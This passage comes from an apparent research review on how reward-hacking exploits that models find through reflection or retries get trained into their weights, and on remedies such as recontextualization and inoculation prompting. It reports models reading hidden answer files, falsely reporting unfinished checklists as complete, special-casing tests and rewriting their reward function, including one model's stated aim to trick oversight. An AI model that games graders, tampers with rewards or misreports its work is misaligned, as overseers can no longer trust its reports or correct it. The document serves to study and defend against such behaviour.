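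This wasn't really reward hacking, because the model probably lowered its own reward by carrying a habit over from easy problems to hard ones. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, and the tool's penalty was only 0.5 units higher, so using the tool raised the expected reward if it increased the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Retries and feedback can therefore lead an agent away from the best-scoring behavior as well as toward it.

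### Ten games of Wordle

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that remember earlier games. The agents played Wordle, in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word, and could also browse a file system where the researchers had hidden the answer. A program recorded a hack whenever an agent opened the answer file. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten games and kept their memory throughout each series.

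The agent often played several games, winning some and losing others, before its first hack. After that, it almost always hacked again in later games, which is why Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive." A simpler explanation is that an agent that has already found the file can return to it. In one reasoning trace, Gemini planned to try the file trick that had worked in the previous game.

Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in the ten-game series. In a separate Wordle experiment, they opened the answer file every time the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to look for it. They were willing to use the exploit but failed to find it, so a single successful search could let them use it for the rest of a series.

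The repeated games don't prove that the first hack caused the later ones. Something earlier in the series, such as a decision to list the folders, could have made all of them more likely. A cleaner test would give agents matching histories that differ only in whether they contain a hack. The experiment on shared records described earlier did this with a teammate's cheating and found a large effect. Opening the file is also an imperfect sign of cheating, because the prompt didn't forbid it and an agent might look out of curiosity, though that explanation is less plausible the fifth time an agent opens it.

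Roth and colleagues also found that most models hacked more in most games when the game was made harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses. One agent with only two guesses read the game's source code and noticed that the program filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to guess a single letter and let the program supply the rest.

All of this knowledge was in the agent's memory. A new series began with an empty memory and the same weights, so the agent had to find the file again.

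### A checklist that nobody had finished

McKee-Reid and colleagues went further in 2024, studying both how models discover exploits through reflection and what happens when models are trained on those exploits. The models they used are now old, but their experiment is still the most direct test of whether exploits found this way can get into the weights. They adapted five tasks from a study by Denison and colleagues, who had trained a model on easy exploits and found that it sometimes went on to rewrite its own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the rate of such rewriting below 1% and describes the study's training conditions as artificial.

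| Task | Request | What earns a passing score |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | Answer a philosophy question from a user who has described their views | Agreeing with the user |
| Tool-use flattery | Rate the user's deliberately bad poems from 1 to 5 | A rating of 3 or more |
| Nudged rubric modification | Confirm that a checklist is complete; a note in the file warns that the user will verify the answer | Reporting the unfinished checklist as complete |
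| Insubordinate rubric modification | The same request without the note | The same false report |
| Reward tampering | Report how many training episodes have taken place, which no file records | Changing the reward function to give a higher score |

The fourth task is the checklist task described earlier. With reflection, gpt-4o-mini cheated in 2% of runs, and other models cheated in up to 97%. In single attempts, gpt-4o-mini never cheated, while gpt-4o cheated in 0.2% of runs and o1-mini in 1.1%.

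More attempts alone would not explain this. At a rate of 0.2%, ten independent attempts by gpt-4o would succeed about 2% of the time. For gpt-4o-mini, zero cases in 10,240 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would succeed at most 0.3% of the time. The 2% observed for gpt-4o-mini is several times higher, so its later attempts must have been better informed.

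However, the context strongly encouraged cheating. The system prompt told the model that it was being trained with reinforcement learning, that nobody would see part of its reasoning, and where to find the code for its training environment. An honest report scored −1 and led to another request to improve, so the model could never complete the checklist tasks successfully by being honest.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a human instead of submitting again. On one set of impossible tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the cheating that follows repeated failure may therefore occur because the scaffold only lets agents submit again.

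Reflection also had a limit. Neither gpt-4o nor gpt-4o-mini discovered reward tampering through reflection alone.

### Training on the attempts that passed

McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained gpt-4o-mini by expert iteration on the first four tasks in order and kept the fifth for testing. They compared two ways of collecting training examples. In standard runs, the model made separate single attempts. In reflective runs, it had up to five attempts in one context, with a score and a reflection after each failure. The attempt that passed went into the training set.

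Both methods were limited to a total of 2.2 million output tokens for each task. This makes the comparison fair because reflections use tokens that could have gone into more attempts. After each task, the researchers fine-tuned the latest version of the model on the passing attempts, then used the fine-tuned model to collect examples for the next task. They ended a run if it produced fewer than ten examples. They tested the models on tasks not yet used in training, with 1,024 single attempts per task and no reflection.

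The table lists how many passing attempts each run collected. A dash means that the run had already stopped.

| Task | Output token limit | Three standard runs | Three reflective runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | 100,000 | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Tool-use flattery | 500,000 | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Nudged rubric modification | 1,500,000 | –, –, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Insubordinate rubric modification | 100,000 | –, –, 342 | 78, 144, – |

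Reflection was wasteful on the first task, where single attempts often passed. It helped on the second, where the three reflective runs collected 161 examples in total, compared with 89 for the standard runs.

In two of the three reflective runs, the trained model very rarely rewrote its reward function on the fifth task without reflecting first. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the change would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". This did not happen in any of the standard runs, and the untrained model never tampered with its reward function in 10,240 single attempts.

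### What six runs can establish

Tampering appeared in two of the three reflective runs and none of the three standard runs, but this difference could easily be luck. If the method made no difference and two of the six runs were going to produce tampering anyway, both would be reflective runs one time in five. The comparison is weaker still because only two reflective runs and one standard run completed all four training tasks. A model that tampered at a rate of one in 1,000 would also show no tampering in 1,024 test attempts about 36% of the time.

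The third task was the bottleneck, and whether a run got past it depended on a few examples. One reflective run continued with 12 examples and would have stopped with nine. With a larger token budget, the other standard runs might also have got past it.

The standard run that finished produced no tampering, even though it had trained on 702 examples of gaming, compared with 251 and 326 in the two reflective runs that finished, so the amount of training data does not explain the result. Examples found through reflection may differ in some way that encourages tampering, but one standard run is too little evidence to show that. The training settings also differed. OpenAI's defaults gave one reflective run eight passes over its 12 examples from the third task, while the standard run had five passes over its 19.

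The tasks also made gaming unusually easy to learn, because nothing else earned a passing score. In ordinary training, most high-scoring transcripts would be honest and would compete with the exploit. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that Denison and colleagues got similar results in a version of the tasks that partly corrects for this. In an earlier draft, McKee-Reid and colleagues wrote that reflection "increases" the model's tendency to learn gaming, but they later changed this to "may increase", which fits the evidence better.

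A longer standard run might also have caught up, because weight updates preserve some of what earlier attempts found, even though each attempt starts in a fresh context. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models that could rewrite their own tests during training. At first they wrote tests that their own programs failed, so they went back to solving the problems honestly. When that earned little reward, they began rewriting the tests again, using a different strategy. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), reward hacking developed more slowly when the loophole was harder to work out, but every version of the training eventually came close to full reward. Reflection may therefore matter most when training is short or the exploit is so rare that ordinary sampling never produces it.

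### Evidence that one exploit did reach the weights

The sample counts are better evidence of a lasting change than the reward tampering. The third and fourth tasks involve the same lie about the same kind of checklist and differ only in a note at the top of the file. The untrained gpt-4o-mini never told that lie in 10,240 single attempts at either task.

In the standard run that finished, the model produced 19 passing attempts on the third task within a limit of 1.5 million tokens, or about one per 79,000 tokens if it used them all. After fine-tuning on those attempts, it produced 342 on the fourth task within a limit of 100,000 tokens, or at least one per 292 tokens. Even if each attempt took only 100 tokens, about a third must have passed. The lie had become common in fresh contexts with no score and no reflection, so training had largely assimilated it.

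This happened in a run that never used reflection. It suggests that training can quickly fix an exploit in the weights once a few examples exist, and that reflection supplies the examples. The reflective runs collected 78 and 144 examples on the fourth task, but they were still using reflection then, so their counts don't measure how often the model would have lied on a first attempt.

The researchers tested each model only on tasks it had not trained on, so they did not measure how often an exploit found through reflection recurred on the same task without reflection. That would have been the most useful measurement. The reward tampering results can't substitute for it, because reflection alone had never produced reward tampering. Its appearance after training is a case of one exploit leading to another.

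McKee-Reid and colleagues also don't say whether the failed attempts and reflections stayed in the model's input during fine-tuning, only that the passing attempt joined the training set. Either choice would fit the results, since training with a cue in the input can also make a behavior more common when the cue is absent. Research on useful skills is often more explicit about this. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) lists several methods that train the model to give the improved answer to the original prompt.

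### Related experiments since 2024

There appears to be no larger replication from 2025 or 2026, but several later studies test parts of the process. The closest is *COBALT*, in which Chen and colleagues definitely kept the earlier attempts in the training input. To test how the models handle bad feedback, they swapped the expected outputs of two test cases in each problem. The models couldn't edit the tests, but they could change a correct program to pass an incorrect test.

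| Model | Hacking errors before training | After training | After training that included wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

The models' improvement at programming is too small to explain increases of more than threefold. Accuracy on the unaltered problems rose only from 30% to 46% for the first model and from 47% to 57% for the second. This improvement could still account for part of the increases, because the figures count errors over many turns and a model that writes more correct programs has more that it can break.

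The reward came from a separate set of hidden tests, so training never rewarded the models for following a wrong test. It rewarded them for acting on feedback that was normally right, and they then trusted feedback that was wrong. After wrong feedback was added to the training data, that trust no longer earned reward, and the Qwen model ended up making fewer errors than before any training. All measurements were made with the feedback present, so the results are good evidence that training can strengthen a response to a cue, but they don't show how the models behave without the cue.

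After making little progress with reinforcement learning, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned four open models on 371 ready-made examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested the models on other kinds. Because the models were given the exploits, the experiment can show how exploits spread after training, but not whether the models would have found those exploits through reflection.

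Other studies disagree about how closely a trained exploit stays tied to its prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained with a prompt that described the loophole used it almost every time with that description and almost never without it. By contrast, in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that found an exploit during reinforcement learning cheated 49.8% of the time under its training prompt and 53.6% under one that explicitly forbade cheating. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* falls in between, with models that learned a range of context-dependent tricks but only a slight general preference for using them. One possible reason for the difference is that the *Countdown-Code* prompt described the exploit, so the models didn't have to find it themselves.

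## Methods that deliberately train in-context lessons into the weights

Many researchers want agents to retain useful behavior through training, which was not a goal in the experiments on exploits, because a lesson in the prompt takes up input space and disappears when the conversation ends. Their methods let an agent discover a behavior with help and then train it to do the same without help. The results show how well this deliberate transfer works, though mostly on puzzle games, mathematics and web tasks.

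### Attempt, reflect, retry, train

In experiential reinforcement learning, the method of Shi and colleagues, training on each task has five steps:

1. The model attempts the task and receives a reward and written feedback.
2. If the reward is below the maximum of 1, the model writes a reflection. Its input contains the task, the attempt, the feedback and a memory of reflections that helped earlier in training.
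3. The model tries again with only the task and the new reflection in its input.
4. A policy-gradient update trains on both attempts and the reflection, each with its own input left intact. The reflection gets the same reward as the second attempt.
5. If the second attempt earned any reward, a further update trains the model to produce it from the task alone.

Steps 4 and 5 reduce two losses:

L_policy = −E[A × log π(y | x, ·)]

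L_distill = −E[1(r₂ > 0) × log π(y₂ | x)]

E is an average over attempts, and the dot stands for whatever else the input contained. 1(r₂ > 0) equals 1 if the second attempt y₂ earned a positive reward and 0 otherwise. In the earlier two-number example, training on a second attempt raises both b and c under the first loss but only b under the second. The second loss also shrinks as the model improves, because a task that the model solves on its first attempt produces no second attempt to train on.

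Shi and colleagues tested two small models on two grid games and a question-answering task. In FrozenLake the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban it pushes a box onto a target. The researchers hid the rules and replaced the usual symbols with arbitrary letters, so the agent had to work out what everything did. In the question-answering task, HotpotQA, each question requires several searches of Wikipedia. The baseline was ordinary GRPO with about the same amount of computation.

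| Model and task | Ordinary GRPO | Full method | Without memory | Without written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

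The improvements on Sokoban, from 0.06 to 0.87 and from 0.04 to 0.20, are measured from the scores ordinary GRPO reached by the end of training, not from the untrained models' scores. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, which probably explains why it made so little progress on a game where success is rare.

In the last column, the model still got a second attempt, but its input contained the record of the first attempt and, instead of a reflection, a general request to improve. Qwen3-4B reached 0.59 on Sokoban this way, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on written reflections. On FrozenLake, the same variant did worse than ordinary GRPO.

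No variant removes step 5, so the experiment doesn't show how much that step contributed. The policy-gradient update also trains on first attempts, which never include a reflection, and training with a reflection in the input can improve behavior when the reflection is absent. Either could account for part of the result. Comparing the full method with a version that uses only steps 1 to 4 would show how much step 5 adds.

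### A teacher that has the lessons in its prompt

Experiential reinforcement learning trains the model on text that it wrote with help. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student writes its own answer without help, and a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads that answer with the lessons in its prompt. At each position in the answer, the loss is

Σ s(v) × log(s(v) / t(v))

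where s(v) is the student's probability for token v, t(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over possible tokens. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The student therefore learns what the teacher would have done at the points the student actually reaches, including points that follow its own mistakes.

This loss initially changes a rare behavior slowly. In the earlier example, the exploit's rate was 0.7% without the cue and 27% with it, a gap of 4 in log-odds between student and teacher. If we treat the whole exploit as one choice, the initial push on b is 0.0067 × 0.9933 × 4, or about 0.027. That is a tenth of the push from training directly on successful exploits with the cue removed. The student doesn't have to choose the exploit to get this push, because the loss also covers tokens it didn't pick. But the researchers counted only the student's 256 most probable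 tokens at each position, so a token that begins the exploit would get no direct push if it were outside that list.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same loss, and *Flux-OPD* (2026) writes it as an average over many possible lessons. The loss is lowest when the student's log-odds for a behavior equal the average of the log-odds under each lesson. If half the lessons give log-odds of −1 and half give −5, the student should settle at −3, a rate of 4.7%. In the earlier example, the student matched its teacher's average behavior across contexts instead, and ended up using an exploit about 14% of the time. With this loss, a behavior that only some lessons encourage should therefore transfer less strongly than one they all encourage.

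After each practice problem, the model wrote a few general lessons without seeing the correct answer, and the researchers joined these into a long list. In one setting, they scored many such lists on new problems and distilled the best one. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in that setting.

| Task and model | No lessons | Lessons in the prompt | Trained on the teacher's answers | Trained on the student's answers |
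|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

Both kinds of distillation kept the full benefit of the lessons after the researchers removed them from the prompt. The trained models scored slightly higher than the untrained model with the lessons, which the researchers attribute to the additional problems used in training. This small advantage is doubtful because the researchers chose the version of each model that scored highest on the test itself. Each game had only 128 test samples, so the difference between 48.4% and 53.9% on Sokoban is seven samples. The rise from 9.4% is far too large to explain this way.

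The results depend heavily on the setup, however. Sokoban accuracy reached only 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the student instead of staying frozen. The form of the lesson also matters. Putting raw transcripts of earlier problems in the prompt lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.1% to 70.5%, while written lessons raised it to 77.4%.

The researchers did not report how the trained models perform with the lessons back in the prompt, which is one of the four rates needed to distinguish assimilated behavior from cue-dependent behavior. Still, the rate without lessons in the prompt was low before training and high afterward, which is strong evidence of assimilation.

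### Keeping the lesson or removing it

Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Distillation*, trained on the same actions with the lesson either kept in the input or removed, which is the comparison needed in the two-number example. Their agent pauses at regular intervals, or when it fails, to name the step where it went wrong and write a short lesson. The program then restores the environment to that step, and the agent chooses a new action with the lesson in its input. Repeating this produces a tree of alternative attempts.

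Training teaches the model to choose the revised action a′ from the original history h and instruction q, without the lesson:

L_cf = −E[log π(a′ | h, q)]

A second loss trains the model on complete successful attempts so that it doesn't lose skills it already has. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained with GRPO and was tested without the lessons in context. WebShop is a simulated online store where the agent must find a product that fits a description. "Best of 128" is the percentage of tasks that the model solves at least once in 128 independent attempts.

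| Training | WebShop, one attempt | WebShop, best of 128 | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 67.3 | 85.4 | 58.3 | 68.0 |
| Then revised actions, lesson kept | 65.9 | 84.8 | 60.2 | 72.0 |
| Then revised actions, lesson removed | 66.4 | 89.2 | 65.3 | 78.4 |

On Sokoban, removing the lesson improved single attempts by seven points, compared with two points when the lesson stayed in, as expected from the two-number example. On WebShop, neither version improved single attempts. Ge and colleagues calculated the margins of error for single attempts by testing the same trained models 32 times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

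Liao and colleagues, by contrast, got better unaided results in mathematics when they kept the hints in the update. They used reinforcement learning, and removing the hints made training less stable. Ge and colleagues used supervised training on a fixed set of actions, which avoids much of that problem. This difference may explain the disagreement, but no experiment here varies both the training method and whether the hints are kept.

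The best-of-128 scores show a weaker kind of transfer that single-attempt scores can miss. A strategy that a model uses in 0.5% of attempts has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts. On competitive programming problems, counterfactual distillation raised Qwen2.5-72B's best-of-128 score from 37.0% to 47.9%, while its single-attempt score fell from 20.5% to 17.1%. The lessons widened the range of what the model might try without making it more reliable. A rare exploit that entered the weights this way would seldom appear in a short test but would probably appear somewhere in a large deployment.

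### How much the lessons still add after training

The "dual guidance" method in *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* aims to produce a model that reasons well without lessons but can still use them. It runs three rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Lessons accompany every problem in the first round, half in the second and a quarter in the third. Between rounds, a fresh copy of the original model trains on the collected solutions. Half of these are rewritten to remove any mention of the lessons, and the other half still rely on them.

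The table gives average accuracy on six tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Dual guidance, no lessons | Dual guidance, with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.4 | 30.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.1 | 32.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.5 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Without lessons at test time, the trained models beat ordinary GRPO by only one or two points. Giving them lessons added another six or seven. But with lessons, the model also got several rounds of attempts at each problem and wrote new lessons between rounds. Part of the gain therefore comes from this extra work on the test problem, and the comparison exaggerates how much of the benefit stayed outside the weights.

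These gaps are much larger than any in the on-policy distillation results, where the trained student matched the teacher without lessons. One likely reason is that the rules of a small grid game fit in a few sentences that apply to every level, whereas a lesson about one kind of mathematics problem helps with few others. If so, an exploit such as editing the test script should be relatively easy to train into the weights, because one short rule covers every task that uses the script.

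### What stays in the prompt when both can change

Some systems revise the scaffold and the weights together, so an improvement could end up in either. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, keep a population of system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. At each step, the model attempts the same problems under three different prompts. Reinforcement learning updates the weights with each prompt left in the input, while a frozen copy of the original model uses the successes and failures to edit the best-performing prompt.

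The table shows the percentage of problems that DeepSeek-v3.1 solved on two sets of competition mathematics and that gpt-oss-120b solved on questions that require web-style searches.

| What changed | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 57.3 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| Weights only | 56.3 | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| Both together | 60.6 | 45.1 | 48.6 |

Changing the prompts worked about as well as changing the weights in mathematics, but much less well in search. Extra computation doesn't explain the benefit of doing both, since tripling the number of attempts in weights-only training raised BeyondAIME accuracy to only 39.2%.

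Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowledge that can be stated in words goes into the prompts, while skills that are hard to put into words go into the weights. The evolved prompts contain explicit advice, such as when to use a particular counting technique. But the researchers call this division an intuition rather than a measured result. They also say the trained model still needs its evolved prompts to perform best.

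Running the jointly trained weights under the original prompt would show how much of the improvement had entered the weights. Zhang and colleagues propose a related check for individual rules. If deleting a rule from the prompt no longer lowers the score, the rule may have become routine for the model, and a developer could then move it into the weights by context distillation to keep the prompt short. They leave this for future work and caution that people can inspect and correct a rule while it is in the prompt. Several rules the system discovered were slightly wrong but still useful, including one that gave an exact formula where only a lower bound was true.

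In *SIA*, from the company Hexo Labs, a separate language model reads the agent's transcripts and decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the weights. It rewrote the scaffold until progress stalled, then trained the weights. Accuracy at classifying Chinese criminal cases rose from 13.5% to 50.0% with scaffold changes, then to 70.1% after training. The scaffold changes mostly added software such as parsers and search tools. The researchers say training gave the model knowledge that no scaffold edit could provide.

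Their own example doesn't fit this claim very well. On a task of cleaning up gene-activity data, the main discovery after weight training was a two-line step that rounds the results to whole, non-negative numbers. Training may have helped the model find this step, but anyone could add it to the scaffold, so it doesn't have to be stored in the weights. The researchers also didn't test weight training without first improving the scaffold. The legal result has a further weakness, because they describe running the training attempts against the test cases themselves.

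### How an exploit would fare under the same rules

None of these studies was designed to test what happens to an exploit, so how their methods would treat one must be inferred from how they choose training data. The methods use the score at different points in that choice.

| Method | What the model learns to produce | What depends on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | The second attempt, from the task alone | Which second attempts enter training |
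| *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* | Solutions rewritten without the lessons | Which solutions enter training |
| *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* | What the teacher would do with the lessons | Which lessons the teacher gets, in one setting |
| Ge and colleagues | Revised actions and complete successful attempts | Which complete attempts enter training |
| Zhang and colleagues | High-scoring attempts under evolving prompts | The weight updates and the choice of prompts |

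If editing the test script earns full marks, an attempt that does so would pass Shi and colleagues' filter just as an honest solution would. Choosing lessons by score carries a similar risk, even though the distillation loss contains no reward. A lesson that the script alone decides the score could raise results on every coding task and so be chosen over a list of honest programming advice. Ge and colleagues train the model on revised actions without requiring that those actions succeed, so an exploit could enter the training data without ever having worked.

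The risk may remain even if the score is removed from the process. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* trains a small model only on its own explanations of past coding attempts, successful or not. This raised its success rate on a standard set of programming tasks from 44.2% to 49.2%. When the researchers asked for explanations of how to solve the task more directly, later attempts became about 12% shorter, although nothing rewarded brevity. Training on an explanation that presents a rewritten test as a clever fix might change behavior in the same way, but the researchers did not test this.

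The tasks in most of these studies also leave little room for cheating. In Sokoban, for example, a program checks whether the box is on the target, and the agent can only move up, down, left or right. Good results on these tasks show that lessons can enter the weights, but they give little evidence about which lessons would enter if the grader were easier to fool. *SIA* warns that scaffold changes and weight training both optimize for the same fixed grader, so the combined system could score well on it and still fail when conditions change.

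Shi and colleagues ran into the problem in early experiments, when their model reflected after every attempt, including successful ones. The model sometimes used the reflection to produce a shortcut that guaranteed success on that task but was no use on others, which they describe as reward hacking. They then allowed reflection only after attempts that earned less than full reward, which also made training more stable. This rule would not stop the coding agent in the opening example, because that agent reflects after a failure. If its rewritten script then earns full reward, step 5 trains the model to rewrite the script on its first try.

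## Whether the behavior survives when the prompt that produced it is removed

Before training, deleting every transcript that contains an exploit can fail to keep exploits out of the weights. In 2025, researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to cheat, kept only its honest answers, and trained the model on them with the prompt removed. The model then cheated more often than it had before training.

### Honest answers that increased cheating

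The tasks were short programming problems with test cases, one of which expected a wrong result. The model could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, GPT-4o-mini cheated 28% of the time.

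To build the training set, the researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and selected honest ones. A language model then looked for any remaining cheats, and a manual check found two or three it had missed. This left only 146 examples. On new problems of the same kind, a model trained on these answers cheated less than the original model if the prompt was kept in the training input, but more if the prompt was removed.

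The researchers also report that training on honest answers without the prompt led to nearly as much cheating as training only on cheating answers. This comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because the model trained on cheating answers saw the encouraging prompt during training. As in the two-number example, training with a cue should increase the behavior less when the cue is absent. When the researchers removed the prompt from the cheating examples too, cheating rose the most.

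The honest answers included the model's written reasoning, which the prompt had also affected. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one passage, it considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect tests, then decided to write the correct program first. Training on such examples without the prompt teaches the model to think about passing tests when the input doesn't mention doing so.

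Let q be the share of answers in which the model reasons about the tests, r₁ the cheating rate after such reasoning, and r₀ the rate otherwise. The overall cheating rate is

q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀

Training on honest answers should lower r₁ and r₀, but removing the prompt can raise q. The table uses invented figures for two models that reach the same result after training on the same data.

| Model (all figures invented) | Reasons about tests (q) | Cheats after such reasoning (r₁) | Cheats otherwise (r₀) | Cheats overall |
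|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely thinks about tests, before | 10% | 50% | 2% | 7% |
| Rarely thinks about tests, after | 50% | 30% | 1% | 16% |
| Often thinks about tests, before | 90% | 70% | 2% | 63% |
| Often thinks about tests, after | 50% | 30% | 1% | 16% |

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. In every model, training without the prompt again led to more cheating than training with it.

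A model can sometimes pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when they seem unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole result, because it mostly happens between copies of the same base model and the behavior also transferred to other models. It may still have contributed to the result in GPT-4o-mini.

Cheats that escaped the filter probably didn't cause the effect either, because it appeared in a multiple-choice version where the researchers knew which option was the cheat. But they tested only this kind of task, and they doubt the same mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat.

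### Whether training reinforces reasons or only outputs

One of the researchers had long argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded output. If so, rewarding an honest answer that the model reached while thinking about how to pass the tests would strengthen that way of thinking along with the honesty. The experiment's results matched this prediction.

Critics replied that training could make the model more likely to write the kind of reasoning found in its examples without strengthening the internal process that originally produced the text. The first effect is hardly in doubt, because the reasoning is part of the text the model learns to produce. But one critic pointed out that a training update makes the same words more likely in whatever way is easiest, which may mean strengthening a different process.

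The formula for the update supports the critics. Fine-tuning without the prompt follows ∇ log π(y | x), which includes the task x and the recorded text y but not the deleted prompt. Training on the same 146 answers would therefore have had the same effect even if the model had written them for entirely different reasons. Those reasons can affect training only through the text, so the experiment is good evidence that visible reasoning matters but very weak evidence about hidden motives.

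Another critic suggested that the filter may have caused the effect. On problems where cheating is awkward, the model may talk about cheating without doing it, and a filter that removes successful cheats would leave many of those answers in. The researchers replied that with ten samples per problem they could often find an honest answer even where the model usually cheated, which weakens the objection but does not rule it out.

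An obvious experiment would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. If cheating stopped rising, the written reasoning must have caused the increase; otherwise, the programs must contain some trace of the prompt. At least one commenter expected the increase to mostly vanish, and the researchers agreed that the experiment would be valuable but had not run it. Another check would be to rewrite the reasoning to leave out the tests, much as *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* rewrites solutions to leave out the lessons.

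A related problem can arise with a model's reasoning mode turned off. *Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B in this mode on programming problems where it could replace the grader's test function with its own. Before this training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it cheated successfully in 79%.

The researchers then excluded every answer that passed only because of its own test function. The monitor made no mistakes, yet cheating rose to 0.9%, probably because correct programs that also replaced the test function stayed in the training data and this habit kept spreading. Penalizing the cheats instead of excluding them kept the rate at about zero. Here the unwanted act was in the output itself, so the result can be explained without reference to the model's reasons.

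### Training under a more permissive prompt

Some of the researchers from the 2025 experiment also tried the reverse. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, sample answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then train on them as if they had answered a prompt that permits it. The update is

A × ∇ log π(y | x, permissive prompt), with y sampled from π(· | x, discouraging prompt)

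The discouraging prompt makes exploits rarer in the samples. Training on an honest answer teaches the model to be honest even when it has permission to cheat. Training on an answer with an exploit that the grader missed links the exploit to the permission, so less of the resulting increase in exploits should carry over to ordinary prompts.

In one experiment, users told GPT-4.1-mini how they would score its answer, for instance by counting keywords. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each request, kept the one that scored best on this crude measure and fine-tuned the model on it. When they used the same prompt for sampling and training, the model gamed the measure more than before, even if the prompt discouraged gaming. Gaming fell below its original level only when the training prompt was more permissive of it than the sampling prompt.

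A general suggestion to overfit to the scoring criteria also worked better than naming the exact exploit, so developers may not need to predict it. In programming tasks with an incorrect test, forbidding special cases during sampling and encouraging them during training worked best. The method also reduced sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) without making answers worse.

Another early result is less convincing. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that favored lies a lie detector missed, and recontextualization reduced deception. They later found that mismatched prompts had pushed many importance ratios outside the range the training program allowed, so many answers dropped out of the update. Random prompts reduced deception about as much, as did artificially producing the same ratios in ordinary training. The benefit therefore seems to have come largely from weaker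 training rather than from the meaning of the prompts.

Recontextualization can also do slight harm when the grader is already accurate. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization cut it only to 6.0%. Some models also became worse at following instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, the training prompt always told the model to lie, but only about a quarter of its answers were deceptive at the start, so it may have learned that it can ignore instructions. These models were also harder to get to misbehave on request, which is usually good but can make it harder for developers to find flaws in a training task.

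### Asking for the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt but not how the answers are collected. The developer takes examples that contain an unwanted behavior, adds an instruction that asks for it, trains the model on them, and leaves the instruction out afterward. The aim is to make the behavior depend on an instruction that ordinary users are unlikely to give.

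It should work because training reinforces a behavior less when the prompt already makes it likely. In the two-number example, the push on b from one recorded exploit is 1 − p, where p is the exploit's probability under the training prompt. Without a cue, p is 0.7% and the push is 0.99. An instruction that raises p to 95% reduces the push to 0.05, about a twentieth as large. Other features of the training example that the instruction doesn't ask for, such as correct syntax, still get a full push.

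In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, then tested it on unrelated requests. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish in the test, where the instruction was absent, but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was to capitalize instead, the model often used Spanish but almost never capitals.

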